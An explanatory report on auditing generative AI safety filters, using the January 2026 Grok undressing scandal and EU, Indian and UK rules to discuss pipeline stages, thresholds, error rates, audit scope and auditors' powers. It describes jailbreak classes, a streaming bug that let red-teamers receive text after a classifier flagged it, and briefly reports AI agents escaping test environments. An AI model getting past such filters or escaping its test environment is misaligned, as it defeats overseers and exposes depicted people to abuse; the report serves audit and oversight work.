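# Technical audits of generative AI systems' prompt handling and output filters: scope, access and limits

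## How a request passes through a generative AI system and its filters

A generative AI system produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a *prompt*, a request that a user normally writes in ordinary language. Providers forbid some outputs, including instructions for weapons, sexual images of children and faked nudes of real people, and they put filters around the model to enforce the ban. A technical audit tests whether those safeguards work as the provider claims or as a rule requires. The auditor examines the *pipeline*, which is the whole path from a user's request to the delivered answer, including the model and every filter.

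### One photo edit, from upload to aftermath

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman he knows and asks for a version with different clothes. Such requests caused a scandal in January 2026, when users had Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X, undress real people in photographs, including children. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an estimate of about 6,700 such images an hour.

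The rules that apply to a request depend on whose account it comes from. OpenAI bars children under 13 and tries to keep users it believes to be under 18 from making certain kinds of image, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) (a system card is a provider's own published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards). Part of X's response to the Grok scandal was to limit image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers and to promise to "geoblock" pictures of people in bikinis or underwear wherever they are illegal, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). An auditor's results from one paid account in one country therefore may not apply to other accounts or countries.

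The *input filter* then checks the prompt, the uploaded files or the conversation before or while the model answers. For the photograph, it starts with hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, reports them and bans the account. Hash matching cannot find uncatalogued images, so OpenAI also uses a *classifier*, a model that scores content for a category of harm. Runway, which makes video generators, describes the same two checks in *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

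The system also needs to check the words of the request, both alone and in combination with the photograph. A holiday snapshot and a request for a different outfit break no rule separately, but they may together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a pipeline in which a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy. If the request passes, a separate "safety reasoning model" examines all the text and images before they reach the image generator.

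Software may then rewrite the prompt without showing the user, either to improve the image or to remove prohibited content. Salvaggio calls this shadow prompting. The generator receives words that the user never wrote, so a record of what users typed is an incomplete record of the model's input.

The *system prompt*, the provider's standing instructions placed before the user's words, also shapes the result. Changing a few lines of it can alter a service without retraining the model, and can loosen a safeguard as well as tighten one. In Grok's public system prompt, Salvaggio found a line telling the model that "teenage" or "girl" in an image request does not necessarily mean a minor. In 2025 Grok briefly brought up "white genocide" in answers on unrelated subjects, and the company blamed an employee who had tampered with the system prompt.

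The model may also be trained to decline some requests itself, which is what *refusal* means in the strict sense. In OpenAI's 2025 arrangement, the chat model could refuse first by not calling the image generator, and the prompt filter acted only after a call. The order of the stages varies between products and between releases of the same product.

If nothing has stopped the request, the model generates the image and the *output filter* checks it before or during delivery. OpenAI runs classifiers on its video generator's prompts, output frames and audio transcripts, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. A system can detect unsuitable content without blocking it. Salvaggio points out that Grok already flagged some images as unsuitable for general viewing and put them behind a click when it could have withheld them.

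Delivery affects who sees a picture. ChatGPT shows the edited photograph to the person who asked for it, whereas the Grok account posted its pictures straight to a public feed. Some providers attach a signed record of origin or an invisible watermark at delivery, which helps people trace a picture but does not block it.

The remaining safeguard is enforcement after the fact. OpenAI reviews conversations for biological misuse and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. X announced that it would remove abusive material and report offenders to the police, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026). Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that such measures come too late, since they deal with single pictures while the means of making more stays available. It also objects to geoblocking,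 because a picture made where it is legal can reach the country of the person depicted within minutes. For that person, the objection is plainly right. Suspending an account may still prevent the user's later requests, but an auditor cannot count it as having prevented the first one.

### What the layers catch together

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports test results for each filter layer. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, generated 3,112 images from them and ran an automated grader ten times on each image. The consensus of those judgements was that 685 images broke the policy. The image check caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%) and the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%). At least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%), and both missed the remaining 27.

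If the checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have escaped both (12.7% of 22.8% of 685). The difference between 20 and 27 is small and may be due to chance. Still, an auditor can't assume independence, because multiplying the two filters' miss rates underestimates the share of images that escape both whenever the same images are hard for both to catch.

OpenAI repeated the exercise in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. Only 464 of 6,944 images broke the policy, because the model more often turned a bad request into a harmless picture. The two checks missed 12.5% of those 464, compared with 3.9% of violating images in ordinary mode, perhaps because the remaining violations were subtler. The share of all images that ended safely was almost the same, at 99.2% in thinking mode and 99.1% in ordinary mode. Anyone who looked only at that share would not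 have noticed that the checks missed violating images about three times as often in thinking mode.

### Streamed text

A provider can check a finished image before showing it to the user. But chatbots usually *stream* text, sending it out as the model produces it, so the provider has to choose whether to check the text before or after the user reads it.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, offers customers two ways to filter output. By default, the service holds back a stretch of text, runs the filter on it and then releases or blocks it. With the "Asynchronous Filter", the service sends the text at once and the filter checks it afterwards, so the customer's application has to remove any flagged words already on the screen. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous setting where speed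 is critical and the application can remove flagged text.

Developers are tempted to use the asynchronous setting because it is faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, lists it as a remedy for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. In a forum thread titled *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer who switched to it was delighted with the result. Because developers choose the setting, two applications built on the same model and filter can expose their users to different content.

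Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, instead trained an output classifier that estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The stream stops when this estimate passes a threshold. In a test that offered 405 invited participants money for finding ways past the safeguards, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred English words, after the classifier had flagged the answer. The fault was in the software around the classifier, so no test of the classifier alone would have found it.

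### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most classifiers return a number, and the system blocks or flags whatever scores above a threshold the provider sets. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. Its performance varies a good deal by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.950 for text in the category "sexual" and 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a scale that summarises performance over all possible thresholds, with 1 as perfect. The category for sexual content involving minors covers text only, so a developer who relied on the service to screen photo edits would get no score for that category from the picture.

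The scores of permitted and prohibited requests overlap, so every threshold produces errors. The *miss rate* is the share of prohibited requests or outputs that the safeguards let through, and the *false block rate* is the share of permitted ones that they wrongly stop. In a hypothetical example, a filter checks 1,000 prohibited photo edits and 100,000 permitted ones. With the threshold at 0.9, it stops 800 of the prohibited edits and 100 of the permitted ones, giving a miss rate of 20% and a false block rate of 0.1%. With the threshold at 0.5, it stops 970 prohibited edits and 3,000 permitted ones, and both rates are 3%. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false block rate, while a better classifier can reduce both.

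A provider sets the threshold according to which error it considers worse. In 2025 OpenAI did not allow edits of photorealistic children, and it tuned the classifier that sorted uploads to label doubtful cases "child". On a test set with 1,113 photorealistic images of children, the classifier identified 97% and missed about 33. Only 80% of the images it labelled "child" were correctly labelled, so about 270 others were labelled "child" by mistake. OpenAI accepted these mistakes, although they are a nuisance for adults who look young.

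Adding a layer, like lowering a threshold, can stop more violations but also block more permitted requests. When OpenAI replayed attacks by outside testers against its image filters alone, 95.5% of the results were free of violations, and the system handled 94.1% of permitted requests without wrongly refusing. With the chat model's refusals added, the share free of violations rose to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests handled correctly fell to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the same addition hardly changed either figure. Error rates depend on both the pipeline and the requests used to test it, so they are hard to interpret unless those requests are identified.

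In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fixed how often a filter could block ordinary traffic, typically 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured what got past it. They also split the filter into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate one. The first classifier's threshold can be low because its flags trigger a second check, not a block. The final version, which added a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the 2025 system. Those percentages include both correct and false blocks.

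The pressure to set a high threshold grows with scale. OpenAI says it generates more than 3 billion images a week, though The Next Web notes that nobody has independently audited this figure. At that volume, a false block rate of 0.1% would stop about 3 million permitted requests a week.

Some newer filters use a language model that reads the written policy and reasons about whether content violates it. The wording of the policy then sets much of the threshold, which makes the threshold harder to see and to adjust by a known amount. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

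### Refusal or block?

When a photo edit fails, the user often sees a polite message and no picture, whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The industry's terms also blur this distinction. OpenAI lists its separate policy checks under "Upstream Refusals", and Cunningham and colleagues count filter blocks as refusals too. Sometimes the user sees no sign of either because the model has produced a tamer picture than the user wanted.

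This distinction matters to auditors because if the model's refusals stop nearly everything, a weak output filter has little left to catch, and its weakness will show only when the provider changes the model. An auditor with only user access can count the prohibited images that get through but usually cannot tell which layer stopped the others. That requires some access to the inside of the pipeline.

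### Bypasses

A *bypass*, or jailbreak, is a request that obtains prohibited output while the safeguards are running. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists role-play, gradual escalation and automated rephrasing as broad classes of bypass, and states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Most of the requests behind the Grok pictures of January 2026 were not bypasses, if Just Security is right that trivial prompts sufficed and nothing blocked them.

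A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable method that defeats the safeguards across most or all requests in a harm category. Sharma and colleagues worry most about these, because a novice attempting something like a chemical weapon needs many detailed, correct answers and cannot tell good ones from bad. The required success rate varies. In 2025 they required success on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues, citing that definition, write "a majority". A provider's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on how many questions the method had to answer, and in how much detail.

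### Audits, and the tests they draw on

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that standards are met. Somebody is answerable for the audit's conclusion. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms a particular claim, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system.

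On 14 January 2026, X announced "technological measures" that prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the block was not yet working. An auditor would test X's claim by breaking it into questions that evidence can settle: which ways of reaching Grok, which clothing and which countries the block covers, and the hour it took effect.

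Other kinds of test could supply some of that evidence. A *benchmark* scores a system on a fixed list of requests. The scores allow comparison between systems but do not show what score is good enough. In a *red-team exercise*, people or programs try to make the safeguards fail. One success would disprove a claim that the block always works, but failing to find one would not prove the claim.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do without safeguards. Testers therefore prefer to run it with safeguards switched off or on a "helpful-only" model, one that its developers did not train to avoid harm. For Grok, the test would show whether the image model can make such pictures at all, and hence how much depends on the filters, but not whether the filters work.

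OpenAI reports tests of both safeguards and capability for Images 2.5. It tested the safeguards by running adversarial prompts through the whole pipeline. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a prohibited image. OpenAI tested capability by having the model draw its answers to questions on biology and cyberattacks, then grading them. The model stayed below OpenAI's "High" level of danger in both fields, but OpenAI still applied its filter for biological risks as a precaution.

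Testing a model only through a bypass can make it look less capable than it is. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two bypass methods affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a bypass, but 32.3% and 49% with the two methods. A tester who used only one of these methods would have underestimated the model's score by 25 to 42 percentage points.

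## Setting the scope: system, harm, attacker and pass mark

An auditor asked to "review the filters" needs to agree with the client, before testing starts, on which filters to test, which outputs count as failures, how hard the testers should try to produce them, how many failures are too many and how long the findings should remain valid. Otherwise either of them can pick the definition of failure that suits the results.

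### The Indian order of January 2026

On 2 January 2026, while Grok was still undressing people in images on request, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to X's chief compliance officer in the country. The Tribune's news agency report, *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*, quotes the ministry's demand for a "comprehensive technical, procedural and governance-level review" of Grok, including its prompt processing, output generation, image handling and safety guardrails. The review had to ensure that Grok does not generate, promote or facilitate content containing "nudity, sexualisation, sexually explicit or otherwise unlawful content in any form". X had 72 hours to report on its technical and organisational measures, the compliance officer's role and its action against offending users. Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit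 Content* (2026) confirms that the ministry also told X to enforce its terms of service by suspending or terminating accounts.

The ministry's list of components covers most of the pipeline, which is more than many mandates cover. But the quoted passages do not define "sexualisation", describe the user to guard against, set a tolerated failure rate or give a date on which the result would lapse. They also do not mention an outside reviewer, so X was to examine itself. Read literally, the aim was zero failures, which testing cannot confirm.

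X first replied that it was ready to act against users who made objectionable content. Officials reportedly found this unsatisfactory because X had not clearly explained which technical safeguards would prevent misuse, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*. By 11 January X had deleted 600 accounts, taken down the flagged content and assured the government of "enhanced measures", according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026). The number of deleted accounts does not help estimate whether Grok would refuse further requests for such content.

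The ministry had some reason to be vague. It wanted the abuse to stop within days, and a detailed test plan would have taken time to write and given X room to argue that anything unlisted was allowed. But an auditor working from the same letter would have had to decide nearly everything that determines the result.

### From a rule to a requirement

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a method for this in February 2025, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It is written for developers, but an auditor can follow the same five steps, which the institute summarises in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

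1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The developer takes a rule for users, such as "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", and rewrites it as a duty of the safeguards, which must prevent users from doing so. The institute advises adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from obtaining harmful output, some keep dangerous people out altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
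3. Gather evidence that they suffice, for example from red-teaming or fixed test sets, and have third parties either produce part of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

For the photo edit, a usage rule against undressing people becomes a requirement that the service not deliver such pictures. X's answer to the Indian ministry dealt mostly with users who had broken the rule, but the ministry also wanted to know how Grok would stop users from breaking it.

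The method's weakness is that developers write their own requirements, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Before testing, an auditor should therefore compare the stated requirement with the law and the provider's public promises, and report any gap.

### Products and features

A provider has an interest in leaving its riskiest product out of an assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports under this duty mentioned or assessed Grok.

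Vergnolle studied how Grok's three variants connect to X, legally and technically. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it. The European Commission was still investigating when she wrote, and she wants it to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services at will. Her legal argument is hard to check because her full study was not yet published, but the omission of Grok can be seen in X's own reports.

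Testing one feature on one kind of account takes little work, and the result is easy to interpret. A broader scope takes much more, since four ways of reaching the image model, three account types and five countries make 60 combinations. The same model can behave differently from one product to another, so results from one combination may not hold for the others. A sensible compromise is to list every route to the model, test in full those with the most users or the weakest checks, sample the others and name whatever is left out. The auditor should draw up the list, because the provider may regard a product as separate when its users do not.

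### Prohibited outputs

A provider can also define the harm too narrowly. According to Vergnolle, X's reports treated "protection of minors" mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. An age check does not stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a child. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

An auditor can take the definition of harm from the provider's policy, a public promise or a law. The provider's policy is often the most detailed, but the provider can change it. Users rely on public promises, such as X's promise that Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothes, but a promise may be only a sentence long. A law applies whether or not the provider agrees with it, but legislators rarely write laws with testing in mind.

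The EU's ban on AI "nudification" is a good example of a law that an auditor has to translate. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Its text is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act. One part covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Another covers child sexual abuse material. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list the intimate parts and several exclusions.

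The same edit can count as a failure under one rule and be acceptable under another:

| Edit | Indian letter, read literally | EU ban on intimate material |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable woman put in a bikini without consent | Depends on the meaning of "sexualisation" | Outside, if no intimate part is exposed and nothing is sexually explicit |
| Realistic nude of an identifiable adult without consent | Prohibited | Prohibited |
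| The same picture with the adult's explicit consent | Prohibited | Outside |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | Prohibited | Outside |
| Obvious cartoon nude of an identifiable adult | Prohibited | Outside |
| Existing nude photograph, only brightened | Prohibited | Outside |

The bikini edit matters most here because X's January 2026 promise covers it and the EU ban usually does not. X could therefore break its promise even if Grok passed a test based on the EU ban.

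The provider of a general photo editor that is not marketed for nudes breaks the EU ban only if two conditions are met. The prohibited output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. One prohibited picture is therefore not enough to prove a breach. Auditors can test the first condition by repeating a request across many photographs. For the second, they need to measure the failure rate and test the correction process, for instance by reporting a working bypass and timing the repair. The Irish law firm William Fry thinks that a provider with only contractual terms would struggle to show adequate safeguards (William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026)).

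Three elements of the ban need a decision from the auditor:

**Consent.** A photograph does not show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit. The auditor can therefore count every realistic nude of an identifiable person as a failure unless the service asked for consent and recorded it. This rule is stricter than the law, because some users will have permission that the service never asked about, but it measures something the service controls. It also allows the auditor to use photographs of volunteers, who have arguably consented to the edit by agreeing to the test, because the service cannot tell them from strangers.

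**Likeness.** The ban protects "identifiable" people, but a generator often alters the face slightly when changing the clothes. A friend may still recognise the person by a tattoo or their kitchen. Under the European Union's recitals, a picture is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, even in an absurd setting. The recitals set no threshold for how close the resemblance must be or how many people must notice it. The auditor should therefore choose a rule, such as counting doubtful cases as identifiable, and apply it to every picture.

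**Apparent age.** The recitals' description of child sexual abuse material includes wholly synthetic material. An invented person has no date of birth, so graders can judge age only by appearance. OpenAI labels doubtful uploads "child", which is a reasonable practice to follow. The EU exempts red-teaming from this part of the ban only where national law provides a defence, so the auditor needs legal advice before planning any test that could produce such an image.

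The Commission may settle some of these points. It has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The assumed user

An ordinary user asks plainly and gives up after a refusal or two. Tests with such users need few resources and cover what most people do. They would also have exposed Grok's failure in January 2026, if trivial prompts were enough to get the pictures. But a service that passes may still fail when a user rewords the request.

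A miss rate per request can greatly understate the chance that a persistent user eventually gets prohibited output, because that user tries again, rephrases and copies tricks from public forums. Suppose a pipeline lets through 2% of prohibited requests and a user makes 20 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Attempts on the same photograph are probably not independent, which tends to lower that figure, but a user who learns from each refusal could raise it.

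An expert attacker has time, technical skill and perhaps software that searches for bypasses automatically. It makes sense to assume such an attacker when testing whether a system will give instructions for biological weapons, because one success could be catastrophic. For a photo editor, testing against an expert is expensive and may show that experts can get past the filters, which is of little use for comparing services.

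The EU ban suggests that an audit should test against a persistent user. Its recitals require safeguards that take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", which includes rewording a request but not retraining the model. Because "persistent" has no fixed meaning, the scope should also set a limit on attempts or hours.

### The pass mark

There is no accepted numerical pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models. The EU ban doesn't set a percentage either, and uses only words such as "reliably" and "adequate".

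A pass mark of zero failures lets a provider improve its chances of passing by testing less, because a small test is less likely than a large one to find a failure. This is a problem even for child sexual abuse material, where zero failures is the natural demand. A maximum failure rate avoids the problem if the auditor also counts sampling error against the service. The maximum should reflect the volume of requests. Grok produced an estimated 6,700 undressing images an hour. If safeguards had missed 1% of the requests behind those images, about 67 an hour, or 1,600 a day, would still have got through.

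An auditor can also judge a service against its competitors. The EU recitals encourage this by calling safeguards adequate when they match the "state of the art" and demonstrably prevent prohibited outputs or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Comparison shows what is technically possible, but an auditor who relied on it alone would pass a poor service if its competitors were no better.

For expert attackers, the effort needed to succeed may be more informative than a rate. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates the effort needed to evade its safeguards. The developer then uses the estimate in a quantitative "uplift model" to help argue that the remaining risk is low. Unlike a bare percentage, this ties the pass mark to harm, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions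 about how many people would make that effort.

A service could meet any of these marks by refusing every edit, so the scope also needs to set a maximum false block rate.

### How long the result holds

A review finished by the Indian deadline, about 5 January, would have described Grok before the changes that X said it had made by 14 January. Attackers' methods change too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so any earlier finding about expert attackers needed rechecking.

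The auditor can limit the conclusion to the days of the test, which is the easiest claim to defend but the least useful to a regulator. A conclusion that holds until the system changes is more useful, but it depends on the provider reporting changes to the model, the filters, the thresholds and the system prompt. A fixed expiry date does not depend on the provider's reports and also allows for new methods of attack, although any particular date is somewhat arbitrary. The best option is for the conclusion to expire when the system changes or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

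### A scope statement for a photo editor

The hypothetical service below is a general photo editor available in Ireland, where the EU ban applies. The statement assumes a persistent user and counts failures per photograph, so a photograph counts as a failure if any of 20 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a 1% limit per photograph would allow the service to miss only about one prohibited request in 2,000. The law doesn't set the percentages, the 20 attempts or the 90 days, so the auditor would have to justify them. The statement excludes images of children because testing for them is legally dangerous, and makes the exclusion explicit so that readers don't assume a pass covers them.

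> The audit covers photo editing on the service's website and app, for free and paid adult accounts in Ireland. An output fails if it realistically shows an identifiable adult's intimate parts, or shows that adult in sexually explicit activity, and the service has no record of the adult's consent. If graders are unsure whether an adult is identifiable, they treat the adult as identifiable. The audit assumes a user who makes up to 20 attempts per photograph, using published methods but no modified software. The service passes if, after allowing for sampling error, fewer than 1% of photographs yield a failure and it blocks fewer than 2% of permitted edits. The result lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the model, filters or settings change. Images of children need a separate audit.

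## Who can carry out the audit, and with what legal authority

Anyone from the company's own staff to a journalist with a paid account could test the photo editor against that scope statement. They would see different evidence, and some could not publish a bad result. Readers of an audit therefore need to know who chose the auditor, who paid them, what the auditor could demand to see and who could have kept the findings private.

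| Auditor | Who pays | Who chooses | Usual access | Power to demand evidence | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The company | The company | Widest, including staff and logs | Through the board | The company |
| Paid outside evaluator | Usually the company | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | None beyond the contract | Often the company, under the contract |
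| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, with the company's agreement | Negotiated | Usually none | The government, and the company if the agreement says so |
| Regulator | Taxpayers or industry fees | The law | Whatever the law lets it demand | Yes | The regulator, within confidentiality law |
| Legislative auditor | Taxpayers | The legislature | Government records and public services | Mainly over public bodies | Rarely anyone outside the legislature |
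| Researchers, campaign groups, journalists | Grants, donations, employers | Themselves or their employers | An ordinary account | None | Their employers or a court |

### Auditors without legal powers

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what such a team could examine at an AI developer. Auditing the model, which includes checking whether classifiers still block harmful outputs when someone attacks them, gives the most direct evidence. It also costs the most and delays releases the most, and its findings go out of date fastest. Audits of committees and escalation rules are cheap and their results last, so a company that wants to save money has a reason to choose them, even though they reveal the least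 about its filters.

The audit team can be employees, outside contractors or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them decide whether that person is an insider.

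Companies also hire outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three uses for them: checking the developer's own tests, testing with different methods, and supplying skills or staff that the developer lacks. For a filter, checking the developer's tests might mean rerunning OpenAI's image tests and comparing the results, while testing with different methods would mean designing new attacks. An evaluator who only reviews documents does neither, and the Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation.

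In the Forum's account, developers decide when these assessments happen and how deep they go. It also says that few organisations can do the work and that there are no technical standards for testing advanced models' capabilities, which makes results hard to compare. An evaluator with few possible clients has a reason to avoid upsetting any of them.

A company that chooses which audit reports to publish can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a filter has a serious fault that a competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding, and the company hires five evaluators who work independently. The chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the company will probably have a clean report to publish. A contract that requires the company to publish every report, or at least a list of all the evaluators it hired, would prevent this.

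Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ specialists in testing advanced models and don't need money from the developers whose models they test. But they get inside access by agreement with the developer, so a company that disliked a published finding could cooperate less with the next test.

Legislative auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), work for a parliament or congress. GAO can examine how federal agencies buy, use or supervise AI, but it has no general right to inspect a private company's filters. It can still test a publicly available AI service from outside, and has done so. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists usually have to work from outside too. They can act quickly, as journalists did when they checked X's block on image edits that undress people.

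### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of *general-purpose models*, which perform many kinds of task and often underlie other companies' products. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require these makers to provide documents and other information under Article 91 of the act. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.

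An implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out the procedure for evaluations, the selection of independent experts and proceedings that may end in fines. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives its date of entry into force as 10 August 2026 and notes that it covers the technical means by which providers must grant access. The law firm CMS read the draft as allowing the Commission to require access through APIs (connections that let other software use the model), source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the draft also set criteria for the experts' independence and an open selection process.

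The powers in Article 92 are written for models but could also cover the filters. An expert given only the weights would miss any filter that runs as a separate program, whereas access to the hosting infrastructure could show the filters in operation. An auditor appointed under Article 92 should therefore ask for access to the whole pipeline.

Which regulator supervises the photo editor depends on whose model it uses. The AI Office supervises a product if the same company or group made both the product and the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms, which would include Grok inside X. National authorities supervise most other products. For the products it supervises, the AI Office can send a "simple" request for information, which a company may ignore, but the company risks a fine if its answer is misleading. If the AI Office requests the information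 by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

The Commission sent its first requests for information to model providers in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The external evaluations may help a filter audit, but the training-data summaries do not show whether a filter works.

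In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A regulator that relies on companies' reports can therefore miss incidents that the companies did not notice.

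The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also demand measures to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Of the other auditors in the table, only a regulator could force a provider to act on a finding.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, an auditor could not rely on the Commission's powers for a filter that a company has built but not released. The dispute matters less for the photo editor, which people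 in Ireland can already use.

### Ofcom

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 100 lets it demand information from a service, including a live view of a test or demonstration. Under section 104 it can have a "skilled person" report on the service. Ofcom appoints this person or approves the provider's choice. This is useful for filter audits because the provider pays for the work but doesn't control who does it.

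The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. It sets no maximum miss rate for filters, but a filter that fails repeatedly could be evidence that a service has breached these duties. When Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January 2026, it asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before introducing or changing Grok, according to a legal article on Mondaq (2026). The investigation covers both X's procedures and the resulting safeguards.

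According to the same article, a chatbot is outside the act if it meets all three of these conditions: users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Grok's public account on X does not meet the first condition, because other users see its pictures. The legal status of a photo editor that offers neither sharing nor search might depend on whether it can produce pornography, which is close to what the audit is meant to find out.

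In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* said that some chatbots were still outside the Online Safety Act regime. The government plans to give chatbot providers duties concerning illegal harms. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* already allows ministers to make regulations against the risks of illegal AI-generated content, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. Until such rules apply, Ofcom cannot use its Online Safety Act powers against chatbots outside the regime.

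### American audit laws and voluntary pledges

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking procedures than filters. If findings on a filter lapse after 90 days, as in the photo editor's scope statement, one audit a year leaves the filter without current findings for about nine months. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own written safety procedures may also never send the filter a test request.

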